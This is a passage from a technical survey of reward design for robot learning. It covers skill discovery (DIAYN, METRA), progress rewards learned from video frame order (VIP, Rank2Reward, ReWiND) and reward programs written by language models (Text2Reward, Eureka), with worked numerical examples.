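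At the start of each rollout, DIAYN picks a skill $z$ at random from a fixed set and gives it to the policy as an extra input. At first these skills are just labels with no behaviour attached. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at the robot's state and estimates which skill the robot is using. The reward is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability of having picked that skill in the first place. With six skills, $p(z)$ is 1/6. A state in which the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct skill earns 1.69. A state that could equally well belong to any of the six earns 0, and one in which the correct skill gets a probability of only 5% earns −1.20. Each skill therefore moves towards states that the others don't visit, while the discriminator gets better at telling them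 apart.

The full objective also rewards randomness:

$$\mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is largest when the algorithm picks all skills equally often. The second is best when the skill can be identified with certainty from the state. The third grows as each skill acts more randomly. This pushes the skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another skill's states will sometimes enter them.

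Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. The researchers also tried using the cheetah's skills to imitate an expert. The cheetah could stand upright, flip and land on its face, but it could not do a handstand.

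DIAYN's main weakness is that its reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell two skills apart, not on how different they are. Suppose one skill holds a robot's elbow at 10 degrees and another holds it at 12. If the discriminator can reliably distinguish them, both skills earn the maximum reward while the robot stands still. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA* that methods like this often learn simple, static behaviours for that reason.

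### Rewarding distance in time

METRA, their alternative, rewards skills for reaching states that take a long time to reach. A network $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a space with only a few dimensions, and a skill $z$ is now a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z \qquad \text{with} \qquad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \le 1$$

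Over a whole rollout, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential shaping, so the total reward is how far the robot got in direction $z$ on this map. The condition on the right limits states one step apart to a distance of at most 1 on the map, so states $k$ steps apart can be at most $k$ apart. Bending the elbow by 2 degrees might take one step and earn at most 1, whereas crossing a room in 200 steps can earn up to 200. The map has few dimensions, and training uses them for the changes that take longest to make.

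This works with camera images because it doesn't compare pixels. Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA enabled a four-legged robot and a humanoid to learn to travel in many directions from 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the robots could work out where they were. A robot can also use the map to reach a goal image without further training, by choosing the skill that points from $\phi$ of the current image to $\phi$ of the goal.

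Rewarding long journeys is less helpful for a robot arm. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) uses a similar objective and acknowledges that it encourages large movements and hinders the small ones that precise manipulation needs. For example, the last quarter turn of a lightbulb takes only a few steps, so the robot earns much less reward for it than for swinging its arm across the table.

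METRA has also struggled with more complicated bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested it on a simulated humanoid and found near-zero performance on all tasks. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) had more success with a humanoid with 69 degrees of freedom, which learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch. But that method builds its map from recorded reference motions, which are a form of demonstration.

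### Which behaviours are worth having

Neither DIAYN nor METRA distinguishes useful behaviours from useless ones. A robot with a thousand distinct ways of waving its arm has a large repertoire under either measure, even if it can't open a drawer.

The experiments that tested whether discovered skills were useful needed a task reward. Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored highest on a task's reward and trained it further on that reward. Park and colleagues used task rewards to train a controller that chose among METRA's skills. The skills helped in both cases, so skill discovery can help when rewards are sparse. A robot that has already learned to pull on things may open a drawer often enough to learn from a reward for opening it, but someone still has to supply that reward.

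People can also steer which skills the robot discovers. Eysenbach and colleagues got more useful navigation skills from the ant when they gave the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. This requires someone to know that location matters for the task.

Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, used models trained on text and images for part of this job. They multiplied METRA's reward by 1 in desirable states and by 0 in undesirable ones. To tell these apart, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to check whether a camera image was closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". A simulated cheetah trained with plain METRA flipped in over 70% of rollouts. With the CLIP-based score, it rarely flipped and still covered about as much ground.

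In principle, the multiplication means that backward steps can again go unpenalised, so a robot could collect reward by running out upright and rolling back upside down. The low rate of flips suggests that these policies didn't learn to do this.

When Yang and colleagues trained a policy on the CLIP score alone, it learned hardly any movement, so the score was useful only as a filter on METRA's reward. A person also had to recognise flipping as a problem and describe it. Ruling out flips falls far short of identifying the skills a household robot needs, and all of these tests were in simulation. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) again relies on people to judge which skills are relevant.

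Most results on physical robots are about walking, which is still well short of a physical arm discovering how to use a kitchen. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) transferred skills discovered in simulation to a physical four-legged robot, and lists reducing the method's reliance on expert knowledge as future work.

Recent systems for robot arms use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. In *CoachSI* (2026), the model supplies the next step when the policy stalls, and the policy then trains on the relabelled successes. The system in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) chooses its own practice tasks on a physical robot and compares images from before and after each attempt, much as the grasping robots did. Its average success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, but it chose those tasks from a library that people had defined.

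*SkillWeaver* (2026) lets a model explore more freely in simulation by combining four learned skills: pick, place, open and close. The paper acknowledges that these four skills limit what the system can discover. For example, it could not learn to screw in a lightbulb, however long it explored.

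## Rewards learned from the order of frames in videos

Unlike a goal that a robot chooses for itself, a video of somebody opening a drawer shows a behaviour that a person considered worth doing. The robot can also learn a reward from the video without anyone scoring its frames. Later frames in a successful video are usually closer to completion than earlier ones, so each frame's time in the video can serve as its label.

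### Time as a label

The simplest method numbers the frames of a successful video from 1 to $T$ and gives frame $t$ the progress label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

A network learns to predict this label from the images and, usually, a description of the task. When the robot practises, the network predicts its progress from the camera images, and the reward is either that prediction or the change in it.

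Here are two made-up ten-frame videos of a drawer that must open 54 millimetres. In the first, the gripper closes on the handle at frame 4 and pulls steadily. In the second, it starts pulling sooner but slips off at frame 6, and the drawer rolls back. The gripper waits one frame, then grips the handle again.

| Frame | Label | Smooth video (mm open) | Video with a slip (mm open) |
|---|---|---|---|
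| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 36 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 27 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 36 | 18 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 45 | 36 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 54 | 54 |

Unlike the handwritten drawer formula, the labels in the smooth video usefully reward the robot for gripping the handle before the drawer has moved. The reward for the grip is 0.4, and nobody had to choose that value.

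In the second video, the label rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the drawer closes by 18 millimetres. Waiting at frame 7 raises the label by another 0.1, as much as any pull does. The drawer is 36 millimetres open at both frame 5 and frame 9, so if the two images look the same, a network trained on this video with squared error predicts 0.7 for both, the average of their labels.

Smooth videos can also give different labels to the same state. Suppose the arm starts further away and needs 14 frames to grip the handle instead of 4, followed by the same six frames of pulling. The label at the moment of gripping is then 14/20, or 0.7, instead of 4/10, or 0.4, even though the drawer and gripper look exactly the same.

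One solution is to have people mark the stages and mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress, however long the stage takes. Within a stage, each frame's progress label rises steadily until a marked mistake begins, falls at the same rate during the mistake, then rises to the stage's final value. If the label was rising by 0.02 per frame and had reached 0.5, a ten-frame mistake lowers it to 0.3. If the stage ends at 0.8 and 20 frames remain, the label then rises by 0.025 per frame.

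These labels require people to go through the recordings and mark stage boundaries and mistakes by frame. The dataset has 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours of robot operation. The falling label is a convention, since it falls at the same rate whether the robot nudged a parcel or dropped it. The other methods below try to learn more from the timing of frames without this annotation.

### Counting the steps that remain

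In both smooth drawer videos, the gripper closes on the handle with six frames left. Predicting the number of steps left therefore removes the contradiction between 0.4 and 0.7. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model to do this. They used recorded robot trajectories to teach it both to imitate the actions and to predict how many steps remained before the goal. If $d(o, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from image $o$ to goal $g$, the reward is

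$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

An action that lowers the prediction from 30 steps to 28 earns a reward of 2. If the prediction falls below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

This approach can also handle the slip if the network learns from many videos. If most pulls go smoothly, the network learns that a drawer 36 millimetres open is about two steps from done, as in the smooth video. If it has also seen some slips, it learns that a drawer 18 millimetres open with nothing holding the handle is about four steps from done. Letting go now carries a penalty of 2. In a simulated task where one arm inserts a peg into a socket held by the other, the model's prediction of the steps remaining rose when the robot dropped the peg, and stayed high when the robot picked it up at an angle that wouldn't fit.

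The prediction is an average over what the demonstrators did, including their detours. Training on this reward can still produce a policy that is faster than they were. The reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t = -(1-\gamma)\,d(o_{t+1}, g) + \left[d(o_t, g) - \gamma\, d(o_{t+1}, g)\right]$$

The part in square brackets is potential shaping, with $-d$ as the potential. The other part is a penalty at every step, proportional to the number of steps left to the goal. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, as in the paper, a robot 20 steps from the goal receives a penalty of 2 for that step, so it earns more reward by reaching the goal sooner. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on a toy navigation problem in which every demonstration wandered through five waypoints before reaching its target. The policy trained to imitate the demonstrations also took an indirect route, but practice with the reward brought its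 route close to the shortest one.

About 20 hours of practice raised the success rate of physical robots pushing blocks around a table from about 62–63% to 87–88%. Imitation alone did no better with 80% of the available demonstrations than with 20%, so the improvement is hard to attribute to a lack of demonstrations. One person watched three or four robots and stepped in when a block fell off a table or the blocks at a station had not been shuffled for five minutes.

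The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which had not appeared in the robot data. Bananas tend to spin when pushed. After about eight hours on two robots, the success rate had risen from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips.

These strong results depend on a large number of recorded human demonstrations. People produced 181,020 trajectories for the simulated version of the block-pushing dataset alone. Ghasemipour and colleagues list failures unlike anything in the demonstrations as a main challenge for their reward model. In the peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so they added a bonus based on the real success condition.

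### Distance to an image of the goal

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to videos of people, with no robot data. Its method, VIP, trains a network $\phi$ that maps each image to a point. The distance between two points should reflect how long it takes to get from one image to the other, which avoids the problems of comparing pixels.

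Training takes a clip from a video and treats its last frame as the goal, $g$. For a frame $o$ and the next frame $o'$, the objective encourages the distances to satisfy

$$\lVert\phi(o) - \phi(g)\rVert \approx 1 + \gamma\,\lVert\phi(o') - \phi(g)\rVert$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the frame just before the goal should be at a distance of 1 from it, the one before that at 1.9, and the first frame of a ten-frame video at about 6.1. A second part of the objective pulls the first frame and the goal together. Neither part requires a record of the person's actions, so the method can learn from video alone.

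To use VIP on a new task, a person supplies an image of the finished state, and the robot earns a reward whenever its view moves closer to that image on the learned map. Ma and colleagues trained the network on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos. They tested it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks from three camera angles.

In one test, a planner tried many action sequences in the simulator and chose those with the highest reward. It succeeded in about 30% of cases with VIP, and in about 44% when it could try more sequences. With the other image representations, trying more sequences often made results worse, which suggests that the planner was finding errors in those rewards. In another test, policies that learned by trial and error succeeded in 40% of cases with VIP's reward and in none with a sparse reward, even though both used VIP's network to process the images.

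The physical tests used about 20 demonstrations per task. One policy imitated them all equally. Another gave more weight to actions that VIP's reward scored highly. Each percentage comes from ten rollouts:

| Task | Plain imitation | Imitation weighted by VIP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

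Towel folding improved the most, but the robot learned from a fixed set of good demonstrations, not by trial and error with this reward. The reward only had to pick out the important moves in those demonstrations, such as grabbing the towel's edge. That is much easier than scoring the strange behaviour a robot produces when it tries out actions to find reward.

### Keeping only the order

Steps and distances still depend on how fast somebody worked. *Rank2Reward* throws this information away and keeps only which of two frames came first. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, gave each frame $s$ a learned score $u(s)$ and trained the scores to predict the order of pairs from the same video:

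$$P(s_i \text{ is later than } s_j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}$$

If one frame scores 2 and another scores 0, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring frame came later is 88%. This is the standard model for learning from human preferences, but with the order of the frames replacing human judgments. A slow approach to the handle no longer matters, because the grip still comes before the pull. A pause does little damage either, since two identical frames have to get the same score. A drawer that rolls back is still a problem, because the later frame counts as better even though the drawer is less open.

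The method turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, $p(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-u(s)})$. The network is trained only on frames from successful videos, so its scores for other frames can be meaningless. In a simple maze, it gave high scores to areas that no demonstrator had visited, and a robot that always moved towards a higher score might not have reached the goal.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network during practice, to distinguish frames in the demonstrations from frames produced by the robot. If $D(s)$ is its estimate of the probability that a frame came from a demonstration, the reward is

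$$r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha \log\frac{D(s)}{1 - D(s)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much this second network counts. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a strange frame with a progress score of 0.9 but only a 5% chance of being from a demonstration. Its reward is −3.05. A familiar-looking frame with a progress score of 0.5 and a $D$ of 0.5 gets −0.69, so the robot prefers it. Like the penalty proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues, this keeps the robot near behaviour for which the reward makes sense. But it keeps the robot near the *demonstrations* rather than its own starting policy, so it can also guide a robot that has never opened a drawer.

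A physical arm trained this way learned to open a drawer after 6,079 steps of practice. It also learned to push an object around an obstacle and to sweep everything off a table, and even the harder tasks took less than two hours. GAIL, an earlier method, rewards resemblance to the demonstrations without any ranking, which gives the robot little help in reaching the goal. With GAIL, the arm failed to learn the drawer task and left 60% of the objects on the table.

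Each task needs its own videos and its own pair of networks, and the second network is sensitive to changes in the background. Yang and colleagues also trained a version on 20,000 Ego4D clips of people, but they didn't use it to train a robot. In four randomly chosen clips, its output rose when they gave it the correct goal image but didn't rise consistently when they gave it a wrong one.

### Playing videos backwards

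*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes up for the lack of failures by creating them from successful videos. It cuts a video at a random frame $i$ and adds the preceding $k$ frames in reverse order, with labels that fall as the video goes backwards. If the video shows a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, the reversed frames look like the gripper putting the cup down or dropping it.

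With the smooth drawer video, $i = 7$ and $k = 3$, the input is frames 1 to 7 followed by frames 6, 5 and 4. The labels climb from 0.1 to 0.7 and then drop to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 as the drawer closes. A network that has learned to raise its estimate with every new frame gets these examples wrong. To make that shortcut harder, the network receives a position marker for the first frame only, so it can't read off how many frames have passed. Training also includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, all labelled 0.

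In simulation, the researchers had five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of robot arm tasks, and added about 356,000 trajectories from an existing collection of robot data. They first tested whether the rewards made sense on 17 tasks that were missing from the demonstrations. The baselines were:

- LIV, a reward model trained on videos of people in kitchens, with and without further training on the same demonstrations.
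- RoboCLIP, which compares a video with the instruction using a network trained on instructional videos.
- Video-Language Critic (VLC), which learns that later frames should score higher.
- GVL, which asks an unmodified vision-language model to estimate the progress in shuffled frames.

VLC's results show why successful videos alone are a poor test of a reward. On successful demonstrations, the rank correlation between its rewards and time was 0.62, the best of the baselines and not far below ReWiND's 0.79. The researchers then used each model's rewards to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by a policy. On this test, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, ReWiND scored 0.82, the LIV model with further training 0.47, and VLC −0.18, slightly worse than chance. Removing the rewound videos from ReWiND lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.56, but its correlation on successful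 demonstrations only from 0.79 to 0.69.

Better rankings went along with better policies. On eight new simulated tasks, ReWiND reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, about twice that of VLC, while training on a sparse reward stayed near zero. (These figures average the middle half of the results, and the researchers chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably.) On a pair of physical arms, an hour of practice on each of five tasks gave the following averages:

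| Reward | Before practice | After one hour |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 12% | 68% |
| VLC | 8% | 10% |

Two of the five tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, were among those with demonstrations. The other three differed from the demonstrations by having a cluttered scene around a bin, a new arrangement of a cup and a plate, or an instruction to pick up "the fruit-colored object". The phrase "without new demonstrations" in the paper's title therefore holds for variations on familiar tasks. When the researchers tried the reward model on a video of the arms picking up a sponge, handing it over and scrubbing a plate, its scores followed the task poorly.

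Although ReWiND needs no demonstrations for a new task, Zhang and colleagues still had a person reset the scene for every physical attempt and signal whether the robot had succeeded. Success added a bonus to the reward. They couldn't use a threshold on predicted progress, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did, because the range of the predictions varied too much between new tasks.

Rewinding takes so little effort that Robometer, a later reward model trained on data from many robots, also uses it. But many failures, such as a drawer jamming or a cup rolling off the table, don't look like a success in reverse. Some reversed videos also show physically impossible events, such as water flowing back into a jug. These may be harmless, since a robot will never produce them, but the missing kinds of failure are a real gap, which is why Wang and colleagues argue for recording and marking actual mistakes.

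### Videos of people

Far more videos show people than robots. Somebody had to perform and film the task in each video, and often somebody also described what it shows. Using these videos for robots saves work because people have already done this, and the same videos can be used for many tasks at once.

Human hands don't look or move like robot grippers, which makes it difficult to learn robot rewards from human videos. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) addresses this by training a classifier, DVD, to decide whether two videos show the same task. Its labels come from the activities named in a large dataset of human videos, together with a small number of robot demonstrations, rather than from the order of frames. Some pairs match a human with a robot, so the classifier has to learn what a task such as closing a drawer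 has in common across the two.

To perform a task, the robot gets one video of a person doing it. A separate network predicts the video that the robot's camera would record for each of many possible action sequences. DVD scores each predicted video by its similarity to the human one, and the robot carries out the action sequence with the highest score. Adding human videos to the robot data raised the success rate in new settings and on new tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points. The score applies to a whole clip, so it gives little information about which moment helped.

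In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use human videos to learn more than the reward. They train three networks on about a million samples from these videos. The *policy* proposes movements, the *dynamics model* predicts how a movement will change the scene, and the *value model* estimates how close the scene is to success. The policy and the dynamics model represent a movement by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand or gripper is closed, so the same format works for people and robots. The value model takes only the scene as input.

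The value model again uses time as a label, but the outcome determines the sign:

$$V_t = \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T, \qquad r_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{success} \\ -1 & \text{failure} \end{cases}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the labels for a successful ten-frame video rise from 0.39 to 1, and those for a failed one fall from −0.39 to −1. Failed attempts are therefore useful training data if someone records that they failed.

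The robot improves by correcting its failures afterwards. For a moment in a failed rollout, the system finds a similar moment in a successful one. The policy then proposes several movements that suit the current scene but are biased towards what worked in the successful rollout. The dynamics model predicts the result of each, the value model scores the results, and the highest-scoring movement replaces the one the robot made. The policy then trains on the corrected data.

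After two rounds of this, with 20 new rollouts per task in each, average success over seven physical tasks rose from 40% to 81%. The study's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes the improvement as happening "without human intervention". People still steered the robot through 25 demonstrations of each task beforehand, reset the scene between rollouts, and labelled every outcome, though they didn't correct the robot's movements.

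The choice of correction matters a great deal. On the five tasks that used a mobile robot, the researchers kept the rollouts and the proposed movements the same and changed only how the system chose among them:

| Correction used for training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted value | 85.3% |
| Chosen by a vision-language model | 64.0% |
| None | 62.7% |
| Middle predicted value | 57.3% |
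| Random | 52.0% |
| Lowest predicted value | 48.0% |

Each average covers 75 rollouts, so the vision-language model's lead over no corrections is a single rollout. The gap between the highest-valued and random corrections is much larger. The researchers also tested corrections on the robot from 30 failed situations. The robot recovered 19 times with the top-ranked movement, 10 times with the middle one, and once with the lowest.

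These tests measure the combined effect of the value model and the dynamics model, because the value model scores scenes that the dynamics model predicts. Even a good value model would lead to bad choices if those predictions were wrong. The value model also helps label which of the robot's actions were better than usual, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of this labeling. Training with those labels but no corrections already raised success from 41.3% to 62.7%.

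The other parts contribute at least as much. Copying the action from the similar successful moment, without adapting it to the scene, gave a success rate of only 58.7%. When Chen and colleagues trained all three networks on robot recordings instead of human videos, the rate was 61.3%. Switching the dynamics and value models to human videos raised it to 69.3%, and switching the policy as well raised it to 85.3%. Most of the benefit of human videos therefore came through the policy, which is not a reward. Success fell to 65.3% without the robot's earlier unsupervised practice, about three hours of it, which was used to adapt the dynamics and value models.

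The value model is weak at recognizing damage that can't be undone. In eight failed rollouts where the task had become impossible, the system should have rejected every correction, but 18% of the frames after the mistake passed its checks and went into training. These frames made up about 7% of all corrections. A value model trained mostly on people completing tasks has few examples of such damage to learn from.

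## Reward functions written as code by language models

A language model can write a reward function as a short program, like the ones experts write by hand. People can read the program, whereas it is hard to tell why a reward network trained on video scores one frame above another. A simulator can run the program at every step, and nobody has to demonstrate the task. If the program is good enough, experts have much less work to do for each new skill.

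### From an instruction to a program

The model receives an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and a list of the quantities available in the simulator. For a drawer, these include the positions of the gripper's fingers, the position and shape of the handle, how far the drawer is open and how far it has to open. The prompt usually also specifies the form of the answer. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, casts the model as a "reward engineer" and shows it a sample function that takes the positions of an object and a goal and returns a reward. The model chooses which quantities to use and writes code that combines them into one number.

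Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, published several programs that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote in this way. In simplified form, the one for opening a cabinet drawer is:

```
distance = metres from the gripper to the handle
opening  = metres the drawer is open
target   = metres the drawer has to open
effort   = size of the movement command

reward = -0.4 * distance
         +0.4 * (opening - target)
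         -0.2 * effort
if the drawer is motionless:
    reward = reward + 1.0
```

The first term encourages moving the gripper to the handle, the second rewards opening the drawer, and the third discourages large movements. These are reasonable choices, and the reward experts wrote for the same simulated task includes versions of the first two. The bonus at the end makes less sense, because the robot also gets it without touching the drawer. The experts' reward gives a bonus for stillness only once the drawer is open.

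The weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1, but they are not shares of importance, because the terms they multiply have different units. If the drawer has to open 54 millimetres, opening it fully raises the second term by 0.4 × 0.054, or about 0.02 per step. A movement command made up of seven numbers between −1 and 1 can have a size of up to 2.6, which lowers the reward by 0.53 per step. Losing the bonus for one step lowers the total reward by as much as an open drawer raises it over 46 steps.

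A robot may still learn the task from this reward. The experts' code gives its bonus whenever the drawer is open and moving slower than 0.1 metres per second. If the generated program's check has a similar tolerance, the robot can open the drawer in just over half a second and keep the bonus throughout. GPT-4 wrote the same program, with the same weights, for opening a cabinet door, and Xie and colleagues report that generated rewards led to faster learning on that task than the experts' reward. Reading a reward program is therefore a much less reliable way to judge it than training a policy on it.

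### Filling in a ready-made reward

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model much less freedom. People wrote the possible terms beforehand, and the reward always has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is the gap between a quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and a target set by $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight.

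GPT-4 first completes a template that describes the motion in words, for example by naming the object that the robot's palm should approach. Given a second prompt, it translates the description into calls to the ready-made reward terms. For the drawer, one call rewards the palm for being close to the handle (default weight 5), and another rewards the drawer for being fully open (default weight 10). Yu and colleagues set the default weights to make the terms similar in size, so the model mainly has to choose terms and targets. When they skipped the description, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the approach to the handle.

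The system gives the reward to MuJoCo MPC rather than using it to train a policy. MuJoCo MPC uses a physics simulator to search for a short sequence of movements with a high reward. The robot begins the sequence, and the program plans again from the new situation. A user can watch the result in real time and correct it in words. With four instructions, users got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

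The tests covered nine tasks for that robot and eight for an arm with a dexterous hand. For each task, GPT-4 produced ten responses, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The system solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the model combines ready-made skills instead of reward terms. No baseline used a reward that experts had written for the task, so these figures don't show how the model compares with an expert. People also have to write a new template for each type of robot body, and the rewards can't change partway through a task.

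### Writing the whole reward

Text2Reward lets the language model write any code, including conditions such as "once the gripper holds the cube, reward lifting it". Xie and colleagues tested how much these conditions matter by removing them from rewards written by experts, which left plain sums of terms. The resulting rewards still did reasonably well on three simple tasks but failed on three harder ones.

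The model receives the instruction, an expert's summary of the simulator as Python code, and a list of the usual parts of a reward for handling objects. In some tests, the prompt also included a working reward for a similar task. The model writes a dense reward program, which a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to train a policy. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites it. This reduced the share of broken programs from about 10% to nearly zero.

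On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as, or better than, the experts' rewards. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for the experts' rewards, which probably favoured the experts. But the worked examples gave the model an expert's solution to a related problem. The model also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, such as a backflip for a one-legged hopper. The researchers watched 100 rollouts of each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful.

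Text2Reward can also take corrections from people. In one task, the robot had to put one cube on another and let go, but the first policy never let go. Its reward was about 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 for leaving it there, but at most about 1 if the cube fell during the release. A clumsy robot could therefore get less reward by trying to release the cube than by holding it, as with the drawer handle in earlier sections.

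After watching a video of the robot, a person wrote that it should release the cube. The model's revised program subtracted 3 for every step in which the gripper still held the stacked cube. It also added 3 for releasing the cube, but only in a branch that ran while the gripper was still holding it. The robot then succeeded some of the time. After the person asked for a denser reward, it succeeded almost 100% of the time. Both corrections were human feedback, but each was a single sentence, and the person neither wrote nor saw any code. Corrections helped less when the first program was poor.

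### Training a policy on every candidate

Eureka replaces the person's corrections with an automatic search. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
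3. A separate task score, supplied with the benchmark, ranks the policies.
4. The model receives the best program, its score, and the values of its reward terms at several points in training, and uses them to write 16 new programs.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, for up to 400 programs in total. This is practical only because their simulator, Isaac Gym, runs many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors.

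The values of the individual reward terms help because a task score of 0 doesn't show what went wrong. If the penalty for movement falls to almost zero while the reward for opening the drawer doesn't change, the robot has probably learned to stand still, and the language model can penalise movement less. Without these values, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The paper reports that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten types of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% corresponds to 24 tasks and appears to include ties, since the detailed results describe Eureka as matching or exceeding the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. Eureka's reward was the best of hundreds of candidates, selected using the same score as the comparison, while the experts' reward was the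 only candidate they had. This gave Eureka an advantage, though the learning algorithm's settings had again been chosen to suit the experts' reward.

In one example from the paper, an early version of a reward for turning an object in the hand added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded the hand for staying away. The search corrected this in a later version, which rewards closeness, but that version's penalty for fast spinning shrinks as the speed rises, from nearly 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The search selects programs by how well the trained policies score, so a mistake like this can survive if it doesn't lower the score.

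The reward therefore depends on the task score, which people still have to write. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance. The score can also leave out things that people care about. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting gait was slower than the one from the highest-scoring reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

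### Sensible terms, arbitrary numbers

Language models tend to be better at choosing a reward's terms than its numbers. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the moonwalk, for which the model in Language to Rewards set the robot's torso height to 0.3 metres. When asked why, the model replied that the value was "arbitrary and should be adjusted based on the robot's design and requirements".

This anecdote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the template that Yu and colleagues wrote for this robot already contains 0.3 metres as the default height, and their prompt gives the same figure for the robot's normal stance on four feet. The model's explanation of the number did not mention this obvious source.

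Text2Reward's sample programs for lifting a cube, opening a door and opening a drawer all use the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The 0.2 applies to a reward for a successful grasp in the cube program and to a penalty for large movements in the other two. The same three numbers are unlikely to suit all these tasks. Generated weights can still work well. One program for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal had nearly the same structure as the experts' reward but different weights, and it worked better.

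Human experts may also be better at knowing which quantities matter than at combining them. Ma and colleagues suggest this because, when they started the Eureka search from an expert's reward function, the result beat both the original and a search from scratch on every task they tried. A search can correct the numbers in a reward function written by a person or a language model, but it requires many training runs. Zeng and colleagues instead keep the language model's terms and adjust the numbers to agree with how the model ranks the robot's attempts.

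### From exact state to a physical robot

Like handwritten formulas, all these programs need the exact measurements that a simulator provides. Text2Reward assumes that another system supplies them. Three years later, the prompt in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the 3D positions of the gripper, object and goal, along with a ready-made test of success.

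However, the robot doesn't need the reward after training. A policy trained in simulation can run on a physical robot if the robot can supply the inputs the policy needs. Xie and colleagues did this for picking up and stacking cubes, using a depth camera and image-recognition software to estimate the cubes' positions.

A high score in simulation isn't enough if the policy relies on movements that only work in the simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy from the original Eureka could not walk at all on a physical four-legged robot. A policy can raise its simulated score by overworking the motors, and a simulator's friction and weights never quite match the real ones.

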